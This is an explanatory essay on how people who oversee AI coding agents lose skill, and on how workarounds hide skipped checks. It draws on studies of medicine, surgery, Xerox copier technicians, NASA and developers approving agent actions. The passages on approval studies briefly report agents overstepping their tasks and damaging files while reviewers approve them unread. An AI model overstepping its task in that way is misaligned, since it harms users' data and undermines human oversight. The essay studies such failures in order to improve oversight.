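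Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. He thinks it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching missed. He may well be right, but such differences would also make the comparison of detection rates less trustworthy.

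*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling. Together, the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results justify testing people without their AI, but a company couldn't use them to predict how much skill its overseers will lose.

### Cancer specialists who felt their judgement dulling

Detection rates don't measure the judgement a specialist uses when several answers could be right. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of people who plan radiation treatment for cancer. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Staff at a North American hospital system had begun using an AI program, which the researchers call RadPlan, to draft plans that specialists then reviewed and adjusted.

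Early in the program, planning was about 15% faster, the plans scored better on standard measures and staff said they felt more confident. After a few months, some began to worry. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues adopted the phrase "intuition rust" for a gradual dulling of expert judgement that doesn't appear in ordinary performance figures. They report that clinicians' manual skills later declined too.

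The evidence comes from 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, in which people describe their thoughts as they work. The 42 participants were mostly doctors, physicists and planning specialists, but eight were administrators. These methods can reveal a change that speed and quality figures miss, but not how much worse a specialist's unaided plans had become. Even a direct test would be hard to mark because, as the researchers note, five different plans may all be valid for the same patient.

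Participants' reports could overstate or understate the loss of skill. Many had seen AI as a threat to their jobs, which may have made them quicker to notice a decline. But their worries came after their confidence had risen, so hostility to AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some remarks, such as the one about approving plans too quickly, may describe automation bias rather than lost skill. The researchers also changed the situation they were studying. When staff asked for help in deciding how far to trust the AI, the researchers added a feature that showed who had done what to a plan, when and why.

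### Experienced programmers

The software team would learn most from studies of people like themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Their evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study and the cancer specialists' "intuition rust", so the paper doesn't independently confirm either. Passi also worked on the cancer study.

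Their evidence on experienced programmers concerns how programmers check an agent's work. They cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts resemble the automation bias of the colleague who approved the stored prices, and people can take them without having lost any skill. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test how well programmers diagnose problems unaided before they begin relying on agents, and again some months later.

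### Diagnosis and execution

Few of these measurements test diagnosis. Most test execution, such as holding an altitude, or noticing, such as finding a polyp. Casner and colleagues came closest to testing diagnosis in experienced people when they gave pilots false instrument readings. The pilots had to see that something was wrong and then compare instruments to confirm which one had failed. They did worse at this kind of thinking than at handling the aircraft, as the 1971 experiment would suggest.

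If the same is true of programmers, someone could return to the billing code after a year, write a small working function and wrongly conclude that she could still trace a fault through the whole system. But the comparison is loose, because writing code, like tracing faults, is mostly thinking. The closest thing programmers have to a pilot's feel for the controls may be their fluency with a language and its tools. It isn't obvious which of their skills would last and which would fade.

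The faults the pilots faced were also familiar. Orr's copier technicians recognised most faults almost at once, and puzzled over a few that nobody had explained to them. A person might lose the ability to recognise familiar faults but still be able to work out unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. A decline in working out unfamiliar faults would be especially hard to measure, because people in full practice sometimes fail to solve them too.

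## How do beginners learn when the machine does the easy work?

The pilots and doctors who took those tests had learned their jobs before they began relying on automation. Suppose one of the four overseers leaves, and the company replaces her with a graduate who has always built software with AI agents. He has no old skill to lose, but he has to learn the billing system, and beginners have usually learned such things by doing the simple jobs that the agents now do.

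### Starting at the edge of the work

In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described this kind of learning as "legitimate peripheral participation". A newcomer does small, peripheral pieces of the real work from the start and moves towards the full job as others come to trust him. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* quotes their warning that this is a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique. The concept doesn't specify which tasks an employer should hand out, but some of the cases they drew on give more detail.

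*Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (Lave, 1996) draws on Lave's fieldwork between 1973 and 1978 in Monrovia, Liberia, and describes an alley of 250 master tailors and apprentices. They made trousers a pair or two at a time and used one day's profits to buy cloth for the next few pairs. Apprenticeships lasted five years on average. *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, a web page that reprints long passages from the book, gives the order in which apprentices learned. After some practice at hand sewing, pressing and using the treadle machine, they learned the steps of making each garment in reverse order. They started by hemming cuffs and attaching buttons on clothes that someone else had sewn, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally to cut the cloth.

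Learning to sew before learning to cut kept serious failures rare. An apprentice can unpick a bad hem, but a bad cut may ruin cloth that a poor shop can't easily replace. By the time he cut a pair of trousers, he had also sewn enough of them to know why the pieces were that shape. Lave reports that at least 85% of apprentices finished and went on working as tailors, which suggests the system suited them but doesn't measure how well they sewed.

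The connection with diagnosis is clearer in another of the book's cases, Edwin Hutchins's study of navigators on a US Navy helicopter-transport ship. When the ship entered a harbour, six navigators worked out its position together. Some measured the depth of the water or took bearings on landmarks, and the readings passed from post to post until someone combined them on a chart. Novices started by measuring depth and taking bearings, then moved through the posts in the same order as the readings. The person at the chart had therefore done the jobs that produced the numbers he was using. If one bearing didn't fit the others, he would know from experience what mistakes people make when taking bearings. Hutchins thought this made the team better at detecting, diagnosing and correcting errors.

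Routine work also teaches people what normal looks like. A copier technician who has cleared hundreds of ordinary paper jams is more likely to notice an unusual one. Easy tasks are good for trying out ideas, because results come quickly and mistakes do little harm. Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts.

But some routine work teaches very little. Lave and Wenger warned that employers can use apprentices as cheap labour and keep them away from the work they came to learn. A graduate who spends a year resetting customers' passwords, for example, learns nothing about billing.

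### Surgical trainees who became optional

Matt Beane studies how people learn to work with new technology. In more than two years of research on surgical residents, who are doctors training to be surgeons, he saw what happens when experts no longer need a beginner's help. He observed operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 others (Beane, 2018, *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*). IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports that he observed 94 operations, totaling 478 hours.

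In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands in the patient for most of the work, so residents have to take part and can learn by doing so. The da Vinci surgical robot changed this because one surgeon controls all four of its arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. Residents either stood at the bedside sucking out smoke and fluids, or sat at a second console and watched. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane said residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

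The practice residents did get was also worse. Surgeons gave frequent and very public feedback, and sometimes took back control of the robot. A resident who makes a mistake in open surgery keeps working, but on the robot the surgeon takes over completely. The resident can then only sit and go over the mistake, which one resident compared to being a child in a dunce's cap.

A minority of residents learned anyway, through three practices that Beane's journal article *Shadow Learning* (2018) calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed on simulators and watched recorded operations, though their profession prized learning from real ones. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, though norms and policy required an expert to supervise them. Nobody punished or forbade these practices,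 but people didn't discuss them openly, so hospitals didn't know how their surgeons were learning.

Senior surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate well, which left less for the others. The successful residents had become narrow specialists, though most were heading for jobs that needed general skills. Those who never learned still finished their training with the legal right to perform robotic surgery. Patients presumably bore some of the risk, whether their surgeon was a resident working without enough supervision or a qualified doctor who had mostly watched during training.

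Beane's fieldwork convincingly shows how residents lost their practice. It is weaker evidence that the three practices made other residents competent, because the keenest and most talented residents may have been both the most likely to seek extra practice and the quickest to learn. Others in surgical education saw a similar problem, including Green, Abrahamson and colleagues (2018), who argued in *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* that the robot required a rethink of surgical apprenticeship. At least one surgery department now openly offers what shadow learners had to arrange for themselves. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, says its residents who have already worked at the bedside get practice time at the console, where mistakes don't matter.

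### Programmers learning a new tool

An AI agent can make a junior programmer optional in much the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects programmers' learning. They recruited 52 people who wrote in the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. All of them could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked.

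The assistant saved people about two minutes on the task on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding how Trio works. The people who'd had the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, which are the closest to an overseer's job. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and it rests on only a few questions.

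Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had the assistant. Many errors were only typing slips, but others were hard to fix without understanding Trio. For example, Python warns when a program sets up an operation but never runs it. Someone who sees this warning has to learn how Trio starts operations and waits for them, which the quiz tested.

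The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
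| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. Those who kept asking it to fix or check their code were the slowest and learned the least. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so effort seems to help only when it goes into understanding. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understood more may have asked better questions.

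More than half of the study's participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes them as mostly junior. The experiment therefore tested people who were new to a tool, few of whom were new to programming. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, which suggests that even experienced programmers can fail to learn a new system if an assistant does the work.

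The session took about an hour, and nobody tested what participants remembered a week later. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work fast, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. But an agent leaves its user less to do than a chat assistant does, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. That seems likely, though they didn't test it.

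The researchers had trouble finding a group that would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use it did so anyway, and stricter warnings lowered this only to about 25%. They eventually recruited from another platform and checked screen recordings.

### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which compared two AI designs among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbook, some also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest also had a version of that chatbot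 designed as a tutor. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues, reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, a drop of about five points from an average of only 32 out of 100. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

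Bastani and colleagues think the chatbot more likely harmed students because they used it as a "crutch" than because it taught them wrong methods. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but students didn't do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning was most often wrong.

Students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Similarly, a graduate who has spent six months approving agents' changes may mistakenly believe that he understands the billing system.

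The tutor had the right answers and instructions to hold them back, while the chatbot had neither, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. The software team could provide both by using old faults. Somebody has already worked out why the invoices were wrong, so the team could give an agent the full explanation and tell it to offer the graduate only hints. The team couldn't do this with a new fault that nobody understands yet.

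### Novices who kept what they learned

AI help doesn't always leave beginners worse off. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer conversations. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and that newer and less skilled workers gained the most. During occasional outages, workers who had been using the assistant kept some of the improvement. The less experienced ones had also begun to communicate more like the strongest performers.

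Tsipursky notes that this was one kind of work at one company, and that outages are a less reliable test than a long randomised trial. He suggests that the support workers learned because they had to do something with the advice. They could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted, and apply the lesson on the next call. A student who copies an answer gets no such feedback. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits what Shen and Tamkin saw.

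Hints can teach people too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the learning gains of the ChatGPT and tutor groups didn't differ significantly.

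How easily people can get help may also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic puzzle experiment in which people could ask AI for help in the second of three rounds. They asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round, when they had to work alone. Some may have asked because they were already struggling, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

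If the support workers learned because they got feedback, overseeing agents is a poor way to start. A graduate who approves an agent's change doesn't revise it, and if the change is wrong, he may not find out for weeks. The support workers also kept a skill they were using all day, with or without AI. An overseer needs to find faults in someone else's work, and nobody tested the support workers on that.

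### Where the next overseer comes from

The automated plants that Bainbridge worried about still had operators who had once run them by hand. These operators already understood the process when they moved to a desk to watch a computer, so the company got that knowledge for free. Their success didn't show that replacements who started at the desk would do as well, though managers could easily have concluded that anyone could do the job with a little training. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, and warn that people who rely on them while learning a task may never build the basic skills that experts need.

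The four overseers resemble Bainbridge's first operators because they wrote much of the billing code before the agents arrived. Anyone who replaced them would probably start by reviewing the agents' changes, which would be like asking a new apprentice in the tailors' alley to judge how a master had cut a suit.

He could start with simpler jobs, but the team no longer needs him to do them. The masters in Monrovia got some useful work from an apprentice who could sew on buttons. If the graduate spends a day correcting the wording on an invoice and takes up an hour of a colleague's time, the company gets work that an agent could have done in minutes. A beginner's work used to cover part of the cost of training him, but now the company has to bear nearly all of that cost.

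A company can avoid training beginners by hiring people who learned elsewhere, but if most companies do this, there will be fewer such people to hire each year. Beane found that robotic surgery was already producing too few experts to meet demand. Skilled applicants may also become harder to recognise. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site where nothing stops people from using AI, and checked which of them got into two supervised competitions that ban it. Yao argues that people who use AI to support practice and people who use it to avoid practice can produce equally good work with AI, but that the supervised qualifying rounds tend to admit the first group and exclude the second. The team couldn't tell from a portfolio of finished software which kind of applicant it had.

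The main argument against worrying is that future overseers may not need to have done the work by hand. Most programmers today do their jobs without being able to write the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Perhaps the graduate could learn billing by questioning agents about their code and investigating their failures. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who let the AI write everything and then questioned it had the highest scores, but there were only two of them, and they were working on a library that the AI could already use well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what any of them can do alone.

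Until somebody studies beginners over several years, it is safer to give the graduate some of the old work. He could correct the wording on an invoice, then write a test for a discount, and later change how the program bills a customer who switches plans. He could ask an agent how the code works, but he would fix his own errors and look at the agent's version only after finishing his. Lave noted that no master in the alley took on two new apprentices at once, and a team of four probably couldn't teach two beginners at once either. It would be best to start while the people who wrote the billing code are still there, because he will need someone who can tell him when his explanation of a fault is wrong.

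## Why do workarounds form, and what do they hide?

Suppose the team's written procedure tells them to read every change before approving it. The graduate would learn this in his first week. By the end of the month he would probably have noticed that his colleagues read only the changes that worry them and approve the rest because the checkers passed them. This is a workaround, an informal way of getting work done that departs from the official procedure. The log wouldn't show it, because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the change.

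### Two sets of notes at Xerox

The copier technicians' workarounds began with faults that the manual didn't cover. A technician couldn't give up on these faults, because the customer still wanted a working copier and Xerox measured parts costs, service time and return visits. So he found another way to fix the machine, made a note of it and told his colleagues at lunch. If it worked, they used it too. The managers saw only that the copier was running again, and could easily conclude that the manual had been good enough.

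Technicians had good reason not to correct the service managers, who believed that good service was uniform and that uniform service meant following the manual. According to Brand, technicians had to pretend that the manual was sufficient to keep their jobs. One told a researcher from the Palo Alto centre that he never wrote notes in his manual, because they might suggest that he gave nonstandard service. He then showed the researcher his "cheat sheet" of recent tips for difficult problems. The researcher remarked that he was in effect keeping "two sets of books", one for the quality inspectors and one for doing a quality job. He presumably showed the researcher the second set because the researcher wasn't a manager.

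The hidden notes kept customers happy, but they also concealed the manual's faults. Each unmarked copy an inspector saw looked like more evidence that the procedures worked, and the manual's writers couldn't learn which pages had failed. Nobody reviewed the private notes either, so a technician could keep using a bad tip for years. The Eureka database later solved the review problem but not the problem with the manual. Its developers noted that Xerox had no formal process for adding the tips to its manuals.

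### Spare barcodes in a hospital

Workarounds in hospitals can be more dangerous. Many hospitals give nurses a scanner that reads the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. A computer compares them with the doctor's orders and raises an alarm if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied how staff at five American hospitals used barcode scanners to give medicines between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals.

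They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, for example by giving a medicine without scanning the patient. In another, nurses did the steps in the wrong order, recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. In the remaining seven, staff did something unauthorized. For example, nurses printed extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs, carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan the barcodes without going to the bedside.

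The researchers also identified 31 probable causes, which they sorted by where the trouble came from.

| Source of the trouble | Number of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends a tablet of the wrong strength |
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Task | 3 | Scanning is slower than other methods |
| Surroundings | 3 | The nurse can't hear the alarm over the noise |
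| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep |

Some workarounds had physical causes. On certain medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Many carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms, so nurses scanned the medicine in the corridor and then took the scanner inside, where they couldn't see the warning on the cart's screen. Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds. Nurses who muted the alarms, for example, were often trying not to disturb patients.

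If a barcode wouldn't scan, or an alarm seemed wrong, a nurse could override the computer and give a reason. Nurses did this for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. An override skips the check but leaves a record that it was skipped. Scanning a spare barcode stuck to a doorjamb is worse, because the computer records a successful match even if the nurse is standing beside the wrong patient. A hospital that ranked its wards by their override rates might therefore give the best score to the ward that used the most spare barcodes.

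The check that nurses skipped did catch mistakes. Over a year at four of the hospitals, alarms apparently led staff to switch to a different medicine or patient nearly 24,000 times, or about four in every thousand scans. But the researchers didn't measure harm to patients, so they couldn't tell which workarounds were the most dangerous. They probably also missed some workarounds, because nurses knew that someone was watching and a hospital may have adopted some old workarounds as official good practice. The problem has outlasted the equipment they studied. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that a poor fit with clinical work could still easily undermine the technology's benefits.

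### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The technicians and nurses knew they were departing from a procedure. People can also get used to a departure so gradually that they stop seeing it as one.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

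The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the Challenger case because she wanted to study an organization that had broken its own rules. But she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly and consistently followed it, as she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, she argued that NASA's staff had repeatedly seen evidence of a problem and had come to accept it as normal, which she called the "normalization of deviance".

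On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which wasn't supposed to happen. The first time, engineers tested the damage, believed they understood it, and accepted it. The next flight went well. A few launches later the erosion came back, but a second O-ring behind the first held, and NASA waived its requirements so the shuttle could keep flying. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

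Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why evidence of damage to the shuttle didn't alarm the people who were looking at it closely. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which convinced engineers that their latest fix had worked. Unusually bad damage happened in circumstances so rare that nobody expected them to recur. Minor damage eventually became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

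NASA also had a schedule to keep. It always stopped flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but wouldn't stop them to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Every launch had to pass a four-level review, in which other specialists were supposed to challenge the engineers' judgement. But the reviewers depended on information and analysis from the same engineers who had already accepted the erosion, so the review confirmed their decision. Vaughan thinks the rules gave people false confidence, because those who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

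In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too, and engineers had grown to accept it in much the same way. This supports Vaughan's account, but less strongly than it might seem to, because she worked for the board that investigated the accident. The board compared its evidence with her earlier findings, so it was already looking for the pattern she had described.

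### Does it add understanding or remove a check?

A technician's cheat sheet and a nurse's spare barcode both save time, spread among colleagues and break a rule. But the cheat sheet contains information about the copier that isn't in the manual, and the technician can still see whether the repair has worked. The spare barcode disables the comparison that would have caught a mistake, and it gives the nurse no new information about the patient. A team can therefore ask whether a workaround adds understanding or removes a check.

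Official procedures can also do badly on this test. A technician who followed the manual's entry for error code E053 kept replacing parts and learned nothing about the fault.

Some departures do both. The surgical trainees who operated with little supervision gained skill, but they also removed the expert who might have caught their mistakes. A nurse may also give an urgent medicine without scanning it because the delay would be more dangerous than the small chance of a mix-up. The test allows this, and the nurse can use it to identify what she has given up and replace it, perhaps by asking a colleague to read the label and the wristband aloud.

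NASA is a harder case. Its engineers had mostly learned that the shuttle hadn't failed yet, though they would probably have said that every flight added to their understanding. If they had understood the O-ring erosion, they could have predicted how bad it would be on a cold morning, and the next cold launch could have proved them wrong. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who were worried about the cold didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. NASA had also begun to treat the backup O-ring as a reason to accept damage to the first. Anyone who says that a workaround rests on understanding should therefore be able to predict what will happen and say what result would change their mind.

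### Approving what nobody has read

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced, in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw AI agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work and mostly checked its output afterwards, which was difficult because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

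The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Many took the agent's plan and passing tests on trust, and skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when working on something unfamiliar, which is a form of automation bias. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding it looked fine. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said.

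Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, and ask which are worth keeping. Applying the test partly answers that question. Relying on the checkers' results removes a check unless somebody has thought hard about what the checkers cover, and in the invoice case nobody had thought of customers who switch plans. Overseers who trust an agent because they don't know the subject remove a check where they are least likely to notice an error.

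Other habits added understanding. Developers broke large jobs into small pieces so they could test each one separately. One developer asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change, to check whether the main parts were in place and properly connected. Such a diagram may be wrong, but it gives the overseer something specific to compare with the code.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews therefore show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are.

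In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about the actions for which agents request permission, such as running a command or reading a file. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code, and only a fifth of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

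Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Other differences between the groups may explain the gap, but the result gives managers little reason to expect another warning about incidents to help.

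These figures come from developers' own reports, and the sample wasn't representative. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because many people rushed through the questions. Approving an action without close review can also be sensible if it is harmless or easy to undo.

Records of what people do support this too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve nearly all requests for permission to take a single action. When the company showed each hired tester in a coding study one clearly dangerous request, most approved it. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno,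 Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from another researcher, Yan, whose participants supervised agents through a simulated day and explicitly approved most of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task.

Anthropic's users were much more critical of plans, and rejected more than a third of them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which a person can compare with what they wanted, whereas a request to run a command may show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. Sometimes the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen to the files. More often, users had switched the requests off to avoid answering hundreds in one session.

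Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people looked depended on how much time they had, how far they trusted the agent and what could go wrong. They warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since they may just be tired.

So people who use AI agents are in much the same position as the nurses. The official procedure demands more attention than they can give, and their employers judge them on finished work. The result also looks the same in the records. If the software team requires a person to read every change, its log will contain thirty approvals a day, and an auditor could take them as proof of human oversight.

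### Why punishment makes workarounds harder to find

A manager who learns that people are approving changes without reading them may threaten to discipline the next person who does it. But the team still has thirty changes a day to review alongside its other work. The threat increases the risk for anyone who gets caught, but the rule is still just as hard to follow. An overseer could respond by leaving each change open on the screen for two minutes without reading it, then approving it, which would make the log look better.

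People have reacted to pressure in similar ways elsewhere. At Xerox, inspections led technicians to keep clean manuals and hide their notes. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, includes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as one. After the Challenger accident, the managers responsible for the launch decision were transferred or retired early, but NASA's staff still came to accept the loose foam. None of these cases includes a comparison between punishment and another approach, so they can't show how much harm punishment does. A team may also have to act against someone who keeps skipping a check that everyone has agreed to keep. But if several careful people break the same rule, the rule is probably at fault.

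Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching staff instead of punishing them, and making the official procedure easier to follow than to avoid. They say the hospitals' workarounds were "hiding in plain sight". Staff often reported them, committees discussed them and the scanners' makers knew about many, so the hospitals needed to act on what people were already telling them. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds.

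People are more likely to talk about the workarounds they hide if the person asking can't use the answers against them. When Xerox planned to give technicians in Colorado portable radios, the technicians insisted that managers must not listen in. The district manager agreed, but Orr still had to reassure technicians many times that managers weren't allowed to use the radios. The four overseers could meet each week, without whoever assesses their performance, to discuss which rule each of them had skipped and what had made it hard to follow.

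The team could also add a button for approving a change without reading it. Like a nurse's override, this would record that somebody had skipped the check, so anyone investigating the invoices could look at those changes first. It would work only if nobody got into trouble for using it. Asking for a reason probably wouldn't tell the team much. In the hospitals' logs, the only reason recorded for more than three quarters of the medicine overrides was that the barcode wouldn't scan, which didn't show whether the label or the scanner was at fault. Koppel and colleagues used the logs to decide what to observe and ask about next, and the team would have to do the same.

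Somebody then has to act on the answers, or people will stop giving them, like the Xerox veteran who sent in no more ideas after a colleague got the credit for his. If the overseers say they can't read thirty changes a day, the team could require a full reading only for changes that affect money or customers' data, and make the others easy to undo. The team should keep the original rule next to each exception, with the date and the reason. Otherwise it may compare each new limit only with the previous one, and exempt changes of up to ten lines this spring, thirty in the summer and a hundred by the end of the year.

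## How do organizations keep rarely used skill alive?

Even if the four overseers have sensible rules about what to read, they may go months without having to diagnose a serious fault. Nuclear plants and airlines have had this problem for decades, because their staff prepare for emergencies that most of them will never face. Regulators in both industries therefore require a minimum amount of practice.

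### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

*Operators' Licenses* (eCFR, 1987), part of the US federal regulations, sets the rules for people who run nuclear reactors. In the text current in July 2026, a licensed operator at a power plant must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator holds a post that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague doesn't count.

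Before they can go back to the controls, operators who fall short must work 40 hours in the same post under another operator's direction. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over between shifts. Someone who has been away may be out of practice and won't know what has changed, and the supervised hours address both problems.

Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but a quarter may pass without a single fault. Operators therefore also take an operating test every year, and written examinations as part of a training program that repeats at least every two years. The regulations list 27 situations for them to practise, from an ordinary start-up to a break in the main steam line. They practise twelve of these every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, including a malfunction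 in an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant.

A plant can use its own program instead of following this list if the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, approves it. The plant builds such a program by analysing the job, training and testing people for it, and revising the training based on how they then perform at work. Operators who do badly in evaluations get extra training, and the Commission can bar those who fail the examination or the operating test from licensed duties until they complete more training.

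The rules show what a regulator considered prudent, but not how much practice people need. The minimum is only four hours a quarter for operators of research and other non-power reactors, presumably because less can go wrong. These numbers may also change, since the Commission proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the changes would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but the published outline doesn't mention the shift minimum.

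People who run a reactor full-time meet the minimum by working their normal shifts, so it matters mainly for licence holders who have moved to other duties. A software company would gain little by copying the rule, since its overseers already spend every working day overseeing agents. The annual test and the list of situations would be more useful to copy, though they would take people away from their normal work.

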